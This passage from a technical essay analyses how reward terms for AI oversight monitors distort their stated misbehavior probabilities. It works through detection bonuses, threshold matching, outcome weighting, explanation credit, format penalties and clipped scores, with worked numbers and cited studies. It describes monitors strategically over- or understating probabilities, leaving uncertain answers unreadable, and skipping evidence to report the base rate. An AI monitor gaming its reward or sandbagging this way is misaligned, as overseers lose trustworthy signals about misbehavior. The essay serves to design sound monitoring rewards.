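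Adding a false-alarm penalty does not cancel the distortion. With B = C = 0.5, a monitor with a belief of 0.5 still reports 0.5, but it reports 0.05 for a belief of 0.2 and 0.95 for a belief of 0.8. The combined bonus and penalty are then the same as the absolute-error penalty, apart from a constant. The bonus and penalty cancel in expectation only at a belief of C/(B+C), and they push reports for other beliefs away from that point. With B = 0.5 and C = 2, they cancel at 0.8, so a monitor with a belief of 0.5 reports 0.125, and one with any belief below about 0.44 reports 0.

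This design makes honest reports optimal only when B and C are both zero. A developer could add the correction that fixed the absolute-error penalty, but the result would be a Brier score with weight (B+C)/2 plus a fixed reward on misbehavior cases. Raising λ would have the same effect on reports.

### A bonus for crossing the alarm threshold

A developer may prefer to reward the alarm itself. Suppose the alarm sounds when q is at least t. The monitor earns B if the alarm sounds on misbehavior and loses C if it sounds on an innocent case. A monitor with belief p therefore expects to gain Bp − C(1−p) from an alarm, and it can trigger one by raising q to t.

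With B = 0.5, t = 0.5 and no penalty, a monitor whose belief is 0.3 gains by reporting 0.5, which lowers its expected Brier score by 0.04 but adds an expected bonus of 0.15. At a belief of 0.1, reporting 0.5 would lower the expected score by 0.16 and add an expected bonus of only 0.05, so the monitor reports its true belief. The loss equals the bonus when 0.5p = (0.5−p)², or p ≈ 0.191, so the monitor reports 0.5 for every belief from 0.191 to 0.5. To collect the bonus, it states a higher probability than it believes, which is called strategic overconfidence.

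With an added false-alarm penalty of C = 2, a monitor with a belief of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.25 from sounding the alarm. Reporting just under 0.5 avoids this loss and lowers the expected Brier score by only 0.04. The same report gives a higher expected reward than the true belief does for every belief from 0.5 to about 0.771. This strategic underconfidence keeps the alarm silent on cases that are, by the monitor's own estimate, more likely than not to be misbehavior.

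Both versions pool cases about which the monitor holds different beliefs. Under the bonus without a penalty, a reviewer who sorts transcripts by stated probability can't tell a belief of 0.2 from one of 0.5. With the penalty, the same sorting puts a case that the monitor considers 75% likely to be misbehavior next to cases that it honestly reports at 49%. A later correction can't separate these cases using the stated probability alone.

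A larger λ also helps less here than with smooth terms. With the unpenalized bonus, the pooled range is 0.309 wide at λ = 1, 0.135 at λ = 10 and 0.048 at λ = 100. The width shrinks roughly as 1/√λ, because a small change to a report very close to the threshold is enough to earn the whole bonus.

### The matched threshold

Someone who favors detection bonuses can reply that these examples used the wrong threshold. The alarm has a positive expected value when Bp exceeds C(1−p), which happens when p is above C/(B+C). If the developer puts the alarm at exactly

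t = C/(B+C),

then the monitor wants the alarm to sound in the same cases in which an honest report would trigger it. The added term is then proper by itself. Adding it to a Brier score leaves the whole reward strictly proper, so it distorts no reports.

If the alarm threshold t doesn't equal C/(B+C), the monitor misreports some beliefs between the two values. The pooled range starts at t and never extends past C/(B+C), although large bonuses and penalties can make it fill nearly the whole gap. The table includes the operator from earlier, who sets the alarm threshold at 0.02 because they consider a missed sabotage 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

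| Alarm threshold t | Bonus B | Penalty C | C/(B+C) | Beliefs misreported | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.191 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.771 | just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | honest |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0007 to 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.374 | just under 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0102 | 0.02 | none | honest |

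At an alarm threshold of 0.02, a bonus with no penalty makes the alarm sound on nearly everything. An equal bonus and penalty silence it even on some cases to which the monitor assigns more than a one-in-three chance of misbehavior. The penalty that matches this threshold is 1/49 of the bonus, the same ratio as the operator's costs. If a developer sets B and C from the operator's real costs and uses the alarm threshold that those costs imply, the bonus and penalty will match the threshold.

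A matched bonus produces no more alarms than honest reporting would. If a developer wants more alarms, lowering the threshold is a better way to get them. With the unpenalized bonus at t = 0.5, the monitor raises an alarm whenever its belief is at least 0.191. An honest monitor with its alarm threshold set at 0.191 would raise the same alarms, and its reports would still rank the cases.

The matched bonus increases the penalty for errors around the threshold. Suppose a monitor's belief is 0.03 but it reports 0.01, so an alarm set at 0.02 doesn't sound when it should. The Brier score alone penalizes this by 0.0004. The matched bonus with B = 0.5 adds a further loss of about 0.0051, nearly 13 times as much. If the operator later moves the alarm threshold, the reports are still honest, but training will have concentrated on the old threshold.

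### Building every proper rule from alarms

Every proper scoring rule is a mixture of threshold problems, and matched bonuses are problems of this kind. For example, a mixture could consist of 99 alarms with thresholds at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. The monitor reports one number q, and every alarm with a threshold at or below q sounds. For an alarm with threshold c, the monitor loses 0.02(1−c) if the alarm stays silent on misbehavior and 0.02c if it sounds on an innocent case. With penalties in this ratio, sounding the alarm lowers the expected penalty only if the monitor's belief is above c. A monitor with a belief of 0.2 therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 0.2, which makes the alarms below 0.2 sound and keeps those above it silent.

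If the case turns out to be misbehavior, the 79 silent alarms cost the monitor 0.632 in total. If it is innocent, the 20 that sounded cost 0.042. The Brier penalties for the same report are 0.64 and 0.04. With more and more alarms, each carrying a smaller cost, the totals approach the Brier score exactly. For any weight function w(c), the sums become

S(q,1) = −∫ (1−c)w(c) dc, taken from q to 1, and

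S(q,0) = −∫ c·w(c) dc, taken from 0 to q.

With w(c) = 2 these give −(1−q)² and −q². With w(c) = 1/(c(1−c)) they give ln q and ln(1−q).

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, included this representation in a broader method for comparing forecasters that also covers every simple two-decision problem. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, regard the representation's technical conditions as unimportant in practice. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that the result assumes each threshold is the best one for its costs. The mismatched bonuses in the table violate this assumption.

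*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probabilities from several sources, checks the logarithmic case numerically. For each method of combining forecasts, it adds up the extra decision losses over all thresholds, using the logarithmic weights, and the total matches the method's shortfall in logarithmic score to four decimal places. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses the representation to estimate a model's average Brier score without seeing q. Each alarm's penalty depends only on whether q reaches its threshold, so an evaluator only needs to check that at different thresholds. This could help evaluate a monitor that reveals only whether its alarm went off.

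The representation also helps a developer see where a monitor is weak. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting a forecaster's average penalty at each alarm threshold, which gives a Murphy curve. With their scaling, the curve's height at a threshold of 0.5 is the share of wrong verdicts, and the area under it is the average Brier penalty. A monitor whose curve lies below another's everywhere is better however the operator weighs misses against false alarms. If the curves cross, which monitor is better depends on the threshold.

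The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares and found that the Korean Space Weather Agency had a slightly lower Brier penalty than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the Korean agency's logarithmic penalty was infinite, because at least once it gave zero probability to an outcome that occurred. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable to treat such an error as "an unforgivable sin." This severity may be more reasonable for a monitor, because a case given zero probability falls below every alarm threshold.

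### Counting misbehavior cases more than once

Misbehavior is rare in most traffic, so a developer may worry that the innocent cases will dominate training. One response is to multiply the score by m whenever the case is misbehavior. The expected reward becomes

m·p·S(q,1) + (1−p)·S(q,0).

Dividing by mp + 1 − p doesn't change which report is best. It turns the expression into the expected score of an honest monitor whose belief is mp/(mp+1−p), so that is the best report under any strictly proper rule. The odds of misbehavior are simply m times too high. With m = 5, the best reports are:

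| Belief p | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.093 |
| 0.1 | 0.357 |
| 0.2 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.833 |

With this design, the Brier and logarithmic scores give the same numbers, unlike with the other two designs. Raising λ doesn't help, because it scales up the extra copies together with the original score.

Adding misbehavior cases to the training data has the same effect. If the base rate in real traffic is 5% and the developer trains on an even mix, each misbehavior case counts 19 times as much, relative to an innocent one, as it would in real traffic. A monitor that learns the training mix perfectly will be calibrated on that mix, but it will assign 0.5 to a case whose probability in real traffic is 0.05.

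Under this design, different beliefs always lead to different reports, in the same order, and anyone who knows m can recover the belief by dividing the reported odds by m. The danger is that someone will treat the report as a probability without making this correction. With m = 5, an alarm set to sound at a report of 1 in 50 would sound at a belief of about 1 in 250.

### The forecaster's dilemma

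Statisticians have studied the same problem in forecasts of rare disasters. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, observe that the public usually judges forecasters only after an extreme event. If only those cases count, always predicting a calamity is a worthwhile strategy. One of their examples is the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

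The theorem comes from Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*. As Lerch and colleagues explain it, multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes the score improper. The best forecast becomes the true distribution multiplied by the weight and rescaled to sum to 1. For an event with true probability p, weighted m if it happens and 1 if it doesn't, the best forecast is mp/(mp+1−p). If innocent cases carry no weight, the best report is 1 for every case that might be misbehavior. A test that averages the monitor's stated probability over planted sabotage alone also rewards reporting 1 for all such cases.

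Lerch and colleagues show the reversal in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. An informed forecaster predicts the average of the distribution from which each outcome is drawn, and an "extremist" always predicts 2.5 more than that average. The informed forecaster's average absolute error is 0.64 over all outcomes, compared with 2.51 for the extremist, but on the largest 5% of outcomes the extremist does better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35. When the informed forecaster can predict outcomes accurately, it does better even on the extreme ones. Similarly, the exaggeration from overweighting is largest, in absolute terms, when a monitor is uncertain, and small when its evidence nearly settles each case.

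An evaluator can make the same mistake without changing the reward. Monitor B in the earlier example was perfectly calibrated, stating 0.4 on 200 suspicious cases and 0.025 on the other 800. On the 100 cases of real misbehavior, its average stated probability was 0.325. An evaluator who looked only at those cases might conclude that the monitor's probabilities were too low and train it to state higher ones. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes this error in evaluating supermarket sales forecasts. Any item that sold no units on a given day was forecast too high, because expected sales are always above zero. He recommends grouping cases by forecast and comparing each group's forecasts with its outcomes, which is how we measured Monitor B's calibration.

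A developer can emphasize rare events and keep the score proper by weighting thresholds instead of outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan propose scores that do this for forecasts of quantities. When Lerch and colleagues applied such scores to their simulation, emphasizing high values, the informed forecaster again beat the extremist. For a monitor, the equivalent is a weight function w(c) that is large at low thresholds, or a matched bonus at the threshold the operator uses.

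It is less clear how much this emphasis helps. In Lerch and colleagues' first experiments, threshold weighting generally didn't make it easier to tell a correct forecast from a wrong one, and the ordinary logarithmic score did about as well or better. They explain this partly by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which favors the ordinary logarithmic score when one of the competing forecasts is exactly right. They tested finished forecasts, so a monitor that can't be right everywhere might still benefit from the emphasis during training.

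### What developers pay for in practice

The closest published examples are rewards for guardrails, which are models that screen prompts, responses or other content for harm. *RSafe* (2025) gives its guardrail a reward of 1 for an exactly correct prediction and 0 otherwise, plus a reward for following the output format. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which covers text, images, video and audio, combines rewards for format, accuracy and concise reasoning. *SA-DRL* (2026) trains a ransomware detector with rewards of +1 for a correct decision, −2 for a miss and −0.5 for a false alarm. None of these rewards scores a stated probability.

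*SA-DRL* gives its detector +1 for a correct decision, −2 for a miss and −0.5 for a false alarm. On real ransomware, flagging instead of staying silent changes the reward from −2 to +1, so B = 3. On harmless software, it changes the reward from +1 to −0.5, so C = 1.5. If we treat each decision separately, the best policy is to flag when the probability of ransomware exceeds 1.5/4.5, or one third. The threshold would be 0.2 with the penalties alone, since a miss has four times the penalty of a false alarm, so the reward for being right weakens the asymmetry. According to the paper, switching to these rewards from its other reward design cut the rate of misses by 43% and raised the false-alarm rate by only 0.20 percentage points.

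A more elaborate reward comes from Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuardBench*, who trained guardrails to judge whether a prescription is safe for a particular patient. The guardrail gives a verdict of safe or unsafe and sets 17 flags for different kinds of risk. Its reward has these parts:

- 0.5 for the right verdict.
- Up to 2 for the right flags when the case tests one decisive risk, and up to 1.5 otherwise. A wrong verdict reduces this credit to a quarter.
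- 0.2 for filling in all 17 flags, and another 0.3 for getting the verdict and the decisive flag right in one of three categories that the model finds hard.
- Penalties of 1.0 for calling an unsafe prescription safe, 0.3 for each risk flagged wrongly, 0.3 if the flags and the verdict disagree, and at most 0.1 if the answer is too long.

This reward has no probability term either. The team added the penalties for missed unsafe cases and spurious flags after an initial run in which the model caught fewer unsafe prescriptions and flagged risk categories indiscriminately.

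Suppose a prescription either is safe or has exactly one risk, which is not in a hard category. The guardrail must answer either "safe" with no flags or "unsafe" with that one flag. If the risk is real, "unsafe" gets a reward of 2.7 and "safe" gets −0.675, so B = 3.375. If the prescription is safe, "unsafe" gets −0.1 and "safe" gets 2.2, so C = 2.3. The guardrail should therefore answer "unsafe" when the probability of the risk exceeds about 0.41. The two main penalties alone, 1.0 and 0.3, would have implied a threshold of 0.23.

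Suppose a developer adds a Brier score with λ = 1 to one of these rewards and requires the model to flag a case exactly when q is at least 0.5. The table shows which beliefs the model would then misreport as 0.5.

| Reward | B | C | Matched threshold | Beliefs reported as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RSafe* | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | only 0.5 itself |
| *SA-DRL* | 3 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.339 to 0.5 |
| *MedGuardBench*, simple case | 3.375 | 2.3 | 0.41 | 0.407 to 0.5 |

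The developer could avoid the distortion by moving the required cutoff to the matched threshold. In *MedGuardBench* this wouldn't be exact in every case, because B and C depend on how many risks are present and which flags the model sets.

Training also does not reliably produce the report that scores best under a reward. Khosravi and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They applied the same reward formula to 12 models already trained on example answers. For Qwen3-4B, the false-alarm rate (the share of safe prescriptions wrongly flagged) fell from 24.6% to 12.9%, and the share of unsafe prescriptions caught fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. For ShieldGemma-2B, the false-alarm rate rose from 15.4% to 40.1%. The guardrails give only a verdict, so an operator who finds 40% too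 high has no stated probability to compare against a stricter threshold.

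## Explanation credit and format terms

A reviewer who can read a monitor's reasons can check them against the transcript, so developers often reward good explanations. Reward terms for explanations and layout can both distort the stated probability, even though they seem unrelated to it. The designs below are again invented, and each starts from a Brier score with weight λ = 1 unless the text gives another weight.

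### Credit only for flagged cases

Suppose a good explanation earns 0.04 on every case, whatever probability q the monitor states. This credit doesn't depend on q, so the best report is still p. The same holds if the developer gives the credit on only some cases, such as a random tenth or those that turn out to be misbehavior, as long as q doesn't determine which.

Explanations of innocent cases are tedious to grade, though, so a developer might grade only the cases that the monitor flags. If the monitor flags a case at q = 0.5, then a monitor whose belief p is below 0.5 can still earn the 0.04 explanation credit by reporting 0.5. Doing so lowers its expected Brier score by (0.5−p)². The credit exceeds this loss when p is above 0.3, so the monitor reports 0.5 for every belief from 0.3 to 0.5. With the logarithmic score, the range starts at about 0.36.

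The same credit does more damage at a low threshold. For the operator whose alarm sounds at 0.02, raising a report from 0 to 0.02 lowers the monitor's score by at most 0.0004, which is less than the credit, so the monitor flags every case, including those it is certain are innocent. The developer would have to raise λ above 100 before the monitor left any case unflagged.

A detection bonus does no harm if its penalty matches the alarm threshold, but this credit has no matching threshold. The monitor earns it whether or not the misbehavior is real, so J₁ and J₀ are both 0.04, and c·J₁ + (1−c)·J₀ is 0.04 at every cutoff c. More generally, if a term doesn't depend on the outcome, its slopes T′(q,1) and T′(q,0) are equal. The condition for honesty then requires the slope to be zero at every belief, so the term can't vary with q. This rule applies to a grade from anyone who sees only what the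 monitor saw and wrote, and doesn't know the label.

A developer could instead give credit for explanations only when the verdict is right, to avoid rewarding well-written mistakes. The credit then works like the earlier reward for a correct verdict and is harmless only at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.02, the monitor reports just under 0.02 for every belief from 0.02 to 0.18.

### Graders who prefer decisive text

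An explanation may also earn more credit for sounding confident. A simple model of this credit is 0.2·|q−0.5|, which is zero for a report of 0.5 and 0.1 for a report of 0 or 1. For a belief above 0.5, the slope of the expected reward is 2(p−q) + 0.2, so the best report is p + 0.1. For a belief below 0.5, the best report is p − 0.1.

| Belief p | Brier, λ = 1 | Brier, λ = 10 | Logarithmic, λ = 1 |
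|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.085 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.354 |
| 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.441 |
| 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.559 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.828 |

Under the Brier score with λ = 1, a monitor with a belief of exactly 0.5 has an expected reward 0.01 higher if it reports 0.4 or 0.6 than if it honestly reports 0.5. No belief makes a report between 0.4 and 0.6 the best one. Beliefs of 0.49 and 0.51 rest on almost the same evidence, but a reviewer would see reports of 0.39 and 0.61. The monitor reports 0 for every belief up to 0.1, and an alarm set at 0.02 doesn't go off until the belief reaches 0.12.

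### Evidence that graders reward confidence

The most direct evidence concerns reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer and supply the reward for training language models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached either a high or a low confidence score to otherwise identical answers. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence version, even for answers that the original dataset marked as the worse of two.

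Wording has a similar effect. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases expressing certainty or uncertainty to models' answers, without changing whether the answers were correct, and tested how other language models judged them. Most judges were biased against such phrases, especially those expressing uncertainty. The effect was smaller in larger models, so it may be weaker in current judges.

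The effect has not gone away, however, and its size depends heavily on how the judge is set up. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of the answers more assertive and measured how far this shifted the judges' verdicts. The probability of the outcome that the wording favored rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with a baseline procedure, by 8 to 14 points with SCoT, and by at most 2 points with PBP.

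These experiments support the direction of the effect that the model above predicts, but not its size, since none of them measured how a grade for a monitor's explanation changes with q. Even a small effect would matter. If the most decisive text earned only 0.02 more than the least decisive, reports would move by 0.02, and an alarm set at 0.02 would not go off until the belief reached 0.04.

The size of the effect probably differs between graders. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language-model judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. Even when two judges preferred different responses, they usually agreed on which response had more of a given attribute (85.9% of comparisons, excluding two judges strongly biased by the order of the responses). But the attribute weights that best predicted a judge's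 overall choices varied considerably between judges, though each judge's weights were stable across different halves of the data. A developer therefore has to test the grader that will supply the reward.

Work by Cao and colleagues also suggests that a developer could reduce this bias by asking the grader about each attribute separately, then combining the answers with chosen weights and giving assertiveness a weight of zero. They learned such weights from reference labels, which raised the judges' average agreement with those labels from 66.48% to 71.97%. Telling the grader which criteria to use is less dependable, because they found that written rubrics did not directly control the weights. Scoring attributes separately may not remove all of the bias either, since a grader could still rate assertive text as clearer.

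### When the text and the number must agree

A developer might hide q from the grader, so that the grader can reward only the text. Suppose the credit is 0.2·|s−0.5|, where s is the probability that the text conveys to a reader. If nothing ties s to q, the monitor still honestly states q = p but writes text that sounds certain, which gives readers an exaggerated impression of its confidence.

The obvious repair is to check that the two agree. Suppose the developer subtracts κ(q−s)², where κ sets how strict the check is. For a belief above 0.5, the expected reward is, apart from a constant,

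−(q−p)² − κ(q−s)² + 0.2(s−0.5).

The best text has s = q + 0.1/κ, because at that point the credit for sounding surer balances the penalty for disagreeing with q. The best number balances the Brier score against the agreement penalty, which gives

q = p + 0.1.

The check transfers all of the pressure on the text to the stated number q, and κ drops out of the expression for q. With κ = 1, a monitor that believes the probability is 0.6 states 0.7 and writes as if it were 0.8. A stricter check (larger κ) brings the text closer to 0.7, but q stays at 0.7. A looser check reduces the distortion of q only once the text is as certain as it can be. With κ = 0.1, the same monitor writes with complete certainty and states about 0.64.

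An agreement check is harmless if nothing rewards the tone of the text. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches news articles and forecasts the same event on several dates. In one version, the agent keeps a notebook of its evidence and beliefs, and a program checks that the notebook agrees with the forecast. The reward doesn't depend on how well the notebook reads, so the agent can pass the check by making the notebook fit the forecast.

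### Paying for reasons through a reader's forecast

A developer can also reward an explanation according to how much it improves someone else's forecast. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such a scheme mathematically. Experts arrive one at a time, and each gives a supervisor a probability and, optionally, a written rationale. The supervisor then states an updated probability. After the outcome, the expert receives a multiple of the change in the supervisor's logarithmic score, so she earns money if her report improved the forecast and loses money if it worsened it.

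In their model, rationales are useful because they reveal which evidence the experts share. In the earlier example, two monitors each stated 0.2 when the base rate was 5%. A reader should conclude 0.54 if their evidence is independent, but only 0.2 if both relied on the same evidence, and can't tell which is true from the two numbers alone. If the reader knows only that the monitors' evidence has a correlation of 0.5 given the outcome, the probability under the model is about 0.30. With rationales, the reader can identify the shared evidence and count it once. For two such experts, this moves the reader's log odds 12.5% further toward the truth on average.

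Paying an expert only for improving the forecast is not enough to get an explanation from her. A supervisor who trusts her will adopt her number with or without reasons, so if writing them takes effort, the expert does best to leave them out. Srinivasan and colleagues have the supervisor commit in advance to ignoring any report without a rationale, and they make the payments large enough to compensate for the effort of writing one. They prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by changing strategy alone.

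The guarantee of honesty is stronger for probabilities than for rationales. An expert who misstates her probability strictly lowers her expected payment, but any rationale that fits her stated probability earns her the same as the true one. The supervisor can ignore reports whose rationale and probability conflict, but this doesn't rule out false rationales that fit the probability. To make the true rationale pay strictly more, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also rewarding each expert for the accuracy of later forecasts, since later experts can separate new evidence from old only if the earlier rationales are true.

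This scheme suits a monitor because it removes the advantage of decisive text. Suppose the reader starts from the base rate of 0.05 and the monitor assigns a probability of 0.2. If the report brings the reader to 0.2, the monitor's expected reward is 0.140. If forceful writing pushes the reader to 0.5, the expected reward falls to −0.053.

The scheme depends on the reader responding correctly. If a reader moves only half as far in log odds as a report justifies, the monitor would have to state 0.54 to bring the reader to 0.2, so overstating would earn it a higher reward. Srinivasan and colleagues propose using language models as supervisors but report no experiments, and the biases described above make it doubtful that these models would respond to the evidence alone.

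### What an unreadable answer should earn

In Srinivasan and colleagues' scheme, an ignored report earns zero, and an honest one earns at least zero on average, not counting the effort of writing it. Under an ordinary Brier reward, even an honest monitor expects a negative score whenever it is uncertain, so the developer has to be careful about the reward for an output from which the program can't extract q.

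An honest monitor's expected Brier score is −p(1−p), which is never below −0.25. If an unreadable answer scores more than −0.25, a monitor can do better on uncertain cases by giving an unreadable answer.

| Reward for an unreadable answer | Beliefs for which failing pays, Brier | Beliefs for which failing pays, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all except 0 and 1 | all except 0 and 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.113 to 0.887 | 0.021 to 0.979 |
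| −0.25 | none (a tie at 0.5) | 0.069 to 0.931 |
| −1 | none | none |

A reward of −0.1 for bad formatting gives the monitor an incentive to avoid the cases it is most uncertain about by formatting its answer badly. Under the Brier score, a reward of −0.25 never makes failing strictly better, because the monitor can always get −0.25 by stating 0.5. Under the logarithmic score, stating 0.5 gets −0.69, so a reward of −0.25 is far too high. Another safe option is to fill in a default number for a missing answer, because no fixed number has a higher expected score than an honest report.

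The safe reward for an unreadable answer depends on the rest of the reward. If a developer raises λ to 10 to reduce the distortion from other terms but leaves the reward for an unreadable answer at −1, the monitor again gets a higher expected reward by failing when its belief is between 0.113 and 0.887. Counting misbehavior cases five times has a similar effect. The best expected reward from a readable answer can then be as low as −0.48, so if an unreadable answer gets −0.25, failing gives a higher expected reward for beliefs between 0.068 and 0.732.

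In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. During training, they gave any answer without a readable probability a reward of −1, the worst possible Brier reward, which they called the "strict" scheme. During evaluation, they used a "soft" scheme that scored such an answer −0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5.

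The choice of −1 as the score for unreadable answers makes sense in training, even though −0.25 is enough for a monitor that already reports honestly. Early in training, a model may state 0.9 when its evidence supports 0.3, which gives it an expected score of −0.57. If unreadable answers scored −0.25, training would reinforce them over such readable forecasts. With −1, no readable forecast scores worse than an unreadable answer.

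Turtel and colleagues also added guard-rails because some runs produced gibberish or switched languages partway through an answer. A scorer deducts reward for nonsense, out-of-context foreign text and a missing explanation, and can add credit for the quality of the explanation. The formula adds this credit whenever a rationale is present, so it doesn't depend explicitly on q, though the scorer could still give more credit to confident reasoning. They write that any formatting error "zeroes the reward." If this meant the whole reward, an error would receive the same reward as a perfect forecast, since a Brier reward is never above zero. It more likely refers only to the scorer's adjustments.

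Unreadable answers can also mislead an evaluator. If they occur mostly on uncertain cases and the evaluator drops those cases, the monitor's average score will look too good. Tan and colleagues compared several reward functions and found a similar pattern of calibration biases in every test except Qwen 3 (4B) on one set of math problems. They attribute the exception to a high rate of invalid formatting.

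### A penalty that is zero for valid output

Ye and colleagues prove that a format penalty can leave the best forecasts unchanged. Their reward adds to the forecasting score a term that is zero if the output passes every check and negative otherwise. The proof has three steps:

1. The format term is never positive, so an agent's total reward can't exceed its forecasting score.
2. No agent's forecasting score can exceed the best achievable one.
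3. By assumption, some agent achieves that best score while passing every format check, so its total reward equals the best forecasting score.

The highest possible total is therefore the best possible forecasting score, and an agent reaches it only if it forecasts optimally and never receives a format penalty. A fixed bonus for valid output works the same way because it differs from a penalty only by a constant.

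The proof depends on the assumption in its third step. That assumption fails if the required layout can't express the best forecast, such as 0.004 when only whole percentages are allowed, or if a length limit cuts off reasoning that the forecast needs. It also fails if the forecasting score penalizes unreadable answers too little. If an unreadable answer scores −0.1, the best strategy is to leave uncertain cases unreadable, and no agent that follows it can pass the format checks. The format penalty would then have to be at least 0.15 to bring the total down to −0.25.

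Ye and colleagues avoid this by giving an unreadable forecast the lowest possible score, which is −2 because their version of the Brier score, like Brier's original, sums over all outcomes. They also subtract format penalties. In the version without a notebook, the agent loses a third of a point for each of three checks it fails: the answer must be valid JSON (a standard data format), every probability must be a number, and the probabilities must add up to between 0.95 and 1.05. If they add up to 1.2, the program rescales them and scores the result, so the agent loses a third of a point but still has a reason to forecast well.

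Ye and colleagues note that their result applies only to the optimum. The penalty can still change the course of training, and a model may increase its total reward by fixing its formatting while its forecasts stay the same.

### Coarse grids and clipped scores

A required format often limits which probabilities the monitor can state. Tan and colleagues prove that under a proper score that rewards moving the reported probability q toward the outcome, the best allowed report is one of the two allowed values on either side of the monitor's belief. The Brier score favors whichever is nearer. The logarithmic score switches between them at a point slightly away from the midpoint, and unlike the Brier score, it gives an infinite penalty for reporting 0 if the event occurs.

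Suppose the monitor rates suspicion from 0 to 10 and a program divides the rating by 10. Under the Brier score, the monitor reports 0 for every belief below 0.05, so an alarm set at 0.02 misses cases with beliefs from 0.02 to 0.05. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 0 risks a reward of minus infinity, so the monitor reports 0.1 for every belief above 0 and up to about 0.145. The same alarm then sounds on every case with a belief above 0. The monitor follows its incentives under both scores, but the scale is too coarse for this operator. Tan and colleagues used 101 evenly spaced values from about 0.005 to 0.995 in their experiments. With that grid and a Brier score, an alarm set at 0.02 would sound at a belief of 0.0198.

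Their grid also leaves out 0 and 1, which keeps the logarithmic score finite. Developers who allow those values have to limit the score in some other way. Ye and colleagues' logarithmic option replaces the probability given to the actual outcome with 0.001 if it is lower, so the worst score is about −6.91. They show that this floor makes the score improper. If a monitor's belief is below 0.001, stating 0 instead of that belief doesn't change its score when a case isn't innocent, and slightly raises its score in the more common innocent cases.

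The incentive to report 0 also applies to some beliefs above the floor. A report of 0 has an expected reward of p·ln(0.001), which is higher than the expected reward for an honest report whenever the monitor's belief p is below about 0.0027. A floor of 0.01 raises that limit to about 0.027, so the monitor would report 0 for some cases that should set off an alarm with a threshold of 0.02.

Clipping the stated probability itself avoids this problem. If the program changes any q below 0.01 to 0.01 before calculating the score for either outcome, a report of 0 no longer earns the full reward on an innocent case. A monitor with a belief between 0.01 and 0.99 then scores best on average by reporting that belief. All reports below 0.01 earn the same score, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper there, and the operator can't use those reports to rank cases. Tan and colleagues suggest clipping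 at 1/203, or about 0.005, and trace the idea to the "truncated logarithmic scoring system" that Shuford and colleagues described in 1966. The Brier score needs no such limit because its worst value is finite.

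## Reporting the base rate on every case

A monitor can come close to the highest possible average score without examining any of the cases. If 2% of cases are misbehavior, a monitor that reports 0.02 every time is perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier reward is −0.0196, close to the maximum of 0. But its reports are useless to an operator, because an alarm set at any threshold sounds on every case or on none. Forecasts have economic value only if they change someone's decision. In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks uses a constant forecast of the long-run rate as a baseline for measuring the value of other forecasts.

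### Why a monitor might always state 0.02

A monitor that can't tell cases apart has a belief of 0.02 about every case. Reporting 0.02 every time is honest, and only better evidence or better skills can improve the report.

Another monitor might be able to find the misbehavior by looking, meaning any extra work that could change its belief, such as reasoning through a transcript step by step or opening a log file. If it skips this work and reports 0.02, the constant report is strategic. The monitor doesn't have to plan this, because training only has to reinforce answers that skip the work. A strictly proper score doesn't rule this out, because a monitor that hasn't looked knows only the base rate, so its report still matches its belief. The score makes honest reporting the best policy given the information the monitor has, but the monitor may do better by not looking.

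A monitor could also examine a case, arrive at a belief of 0.3, and report 0.02. That report is dishonest and lowers the expected Brier score by 0.078, so it is worthwhile only if an added term raises the expected reward by more than that.

A developer can't tell from the stated probabilities alone whether a monitor is unable to examine the evidence or is able to but doesn't. One test is to remove the length penalty, require the monitor to discuss the evidence before it states a probability, and check whether the probabilities spread out from the base rate. If they do, the monitor already had the ability. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because training may have given the monitor little practice at examining evidence.

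A language model processes the whole transcript before it answers, so it may detect blatant sabotage without extra work. The monitor therefore has an incentive to report the base rate on every case mainly when the evidence takes work to find.

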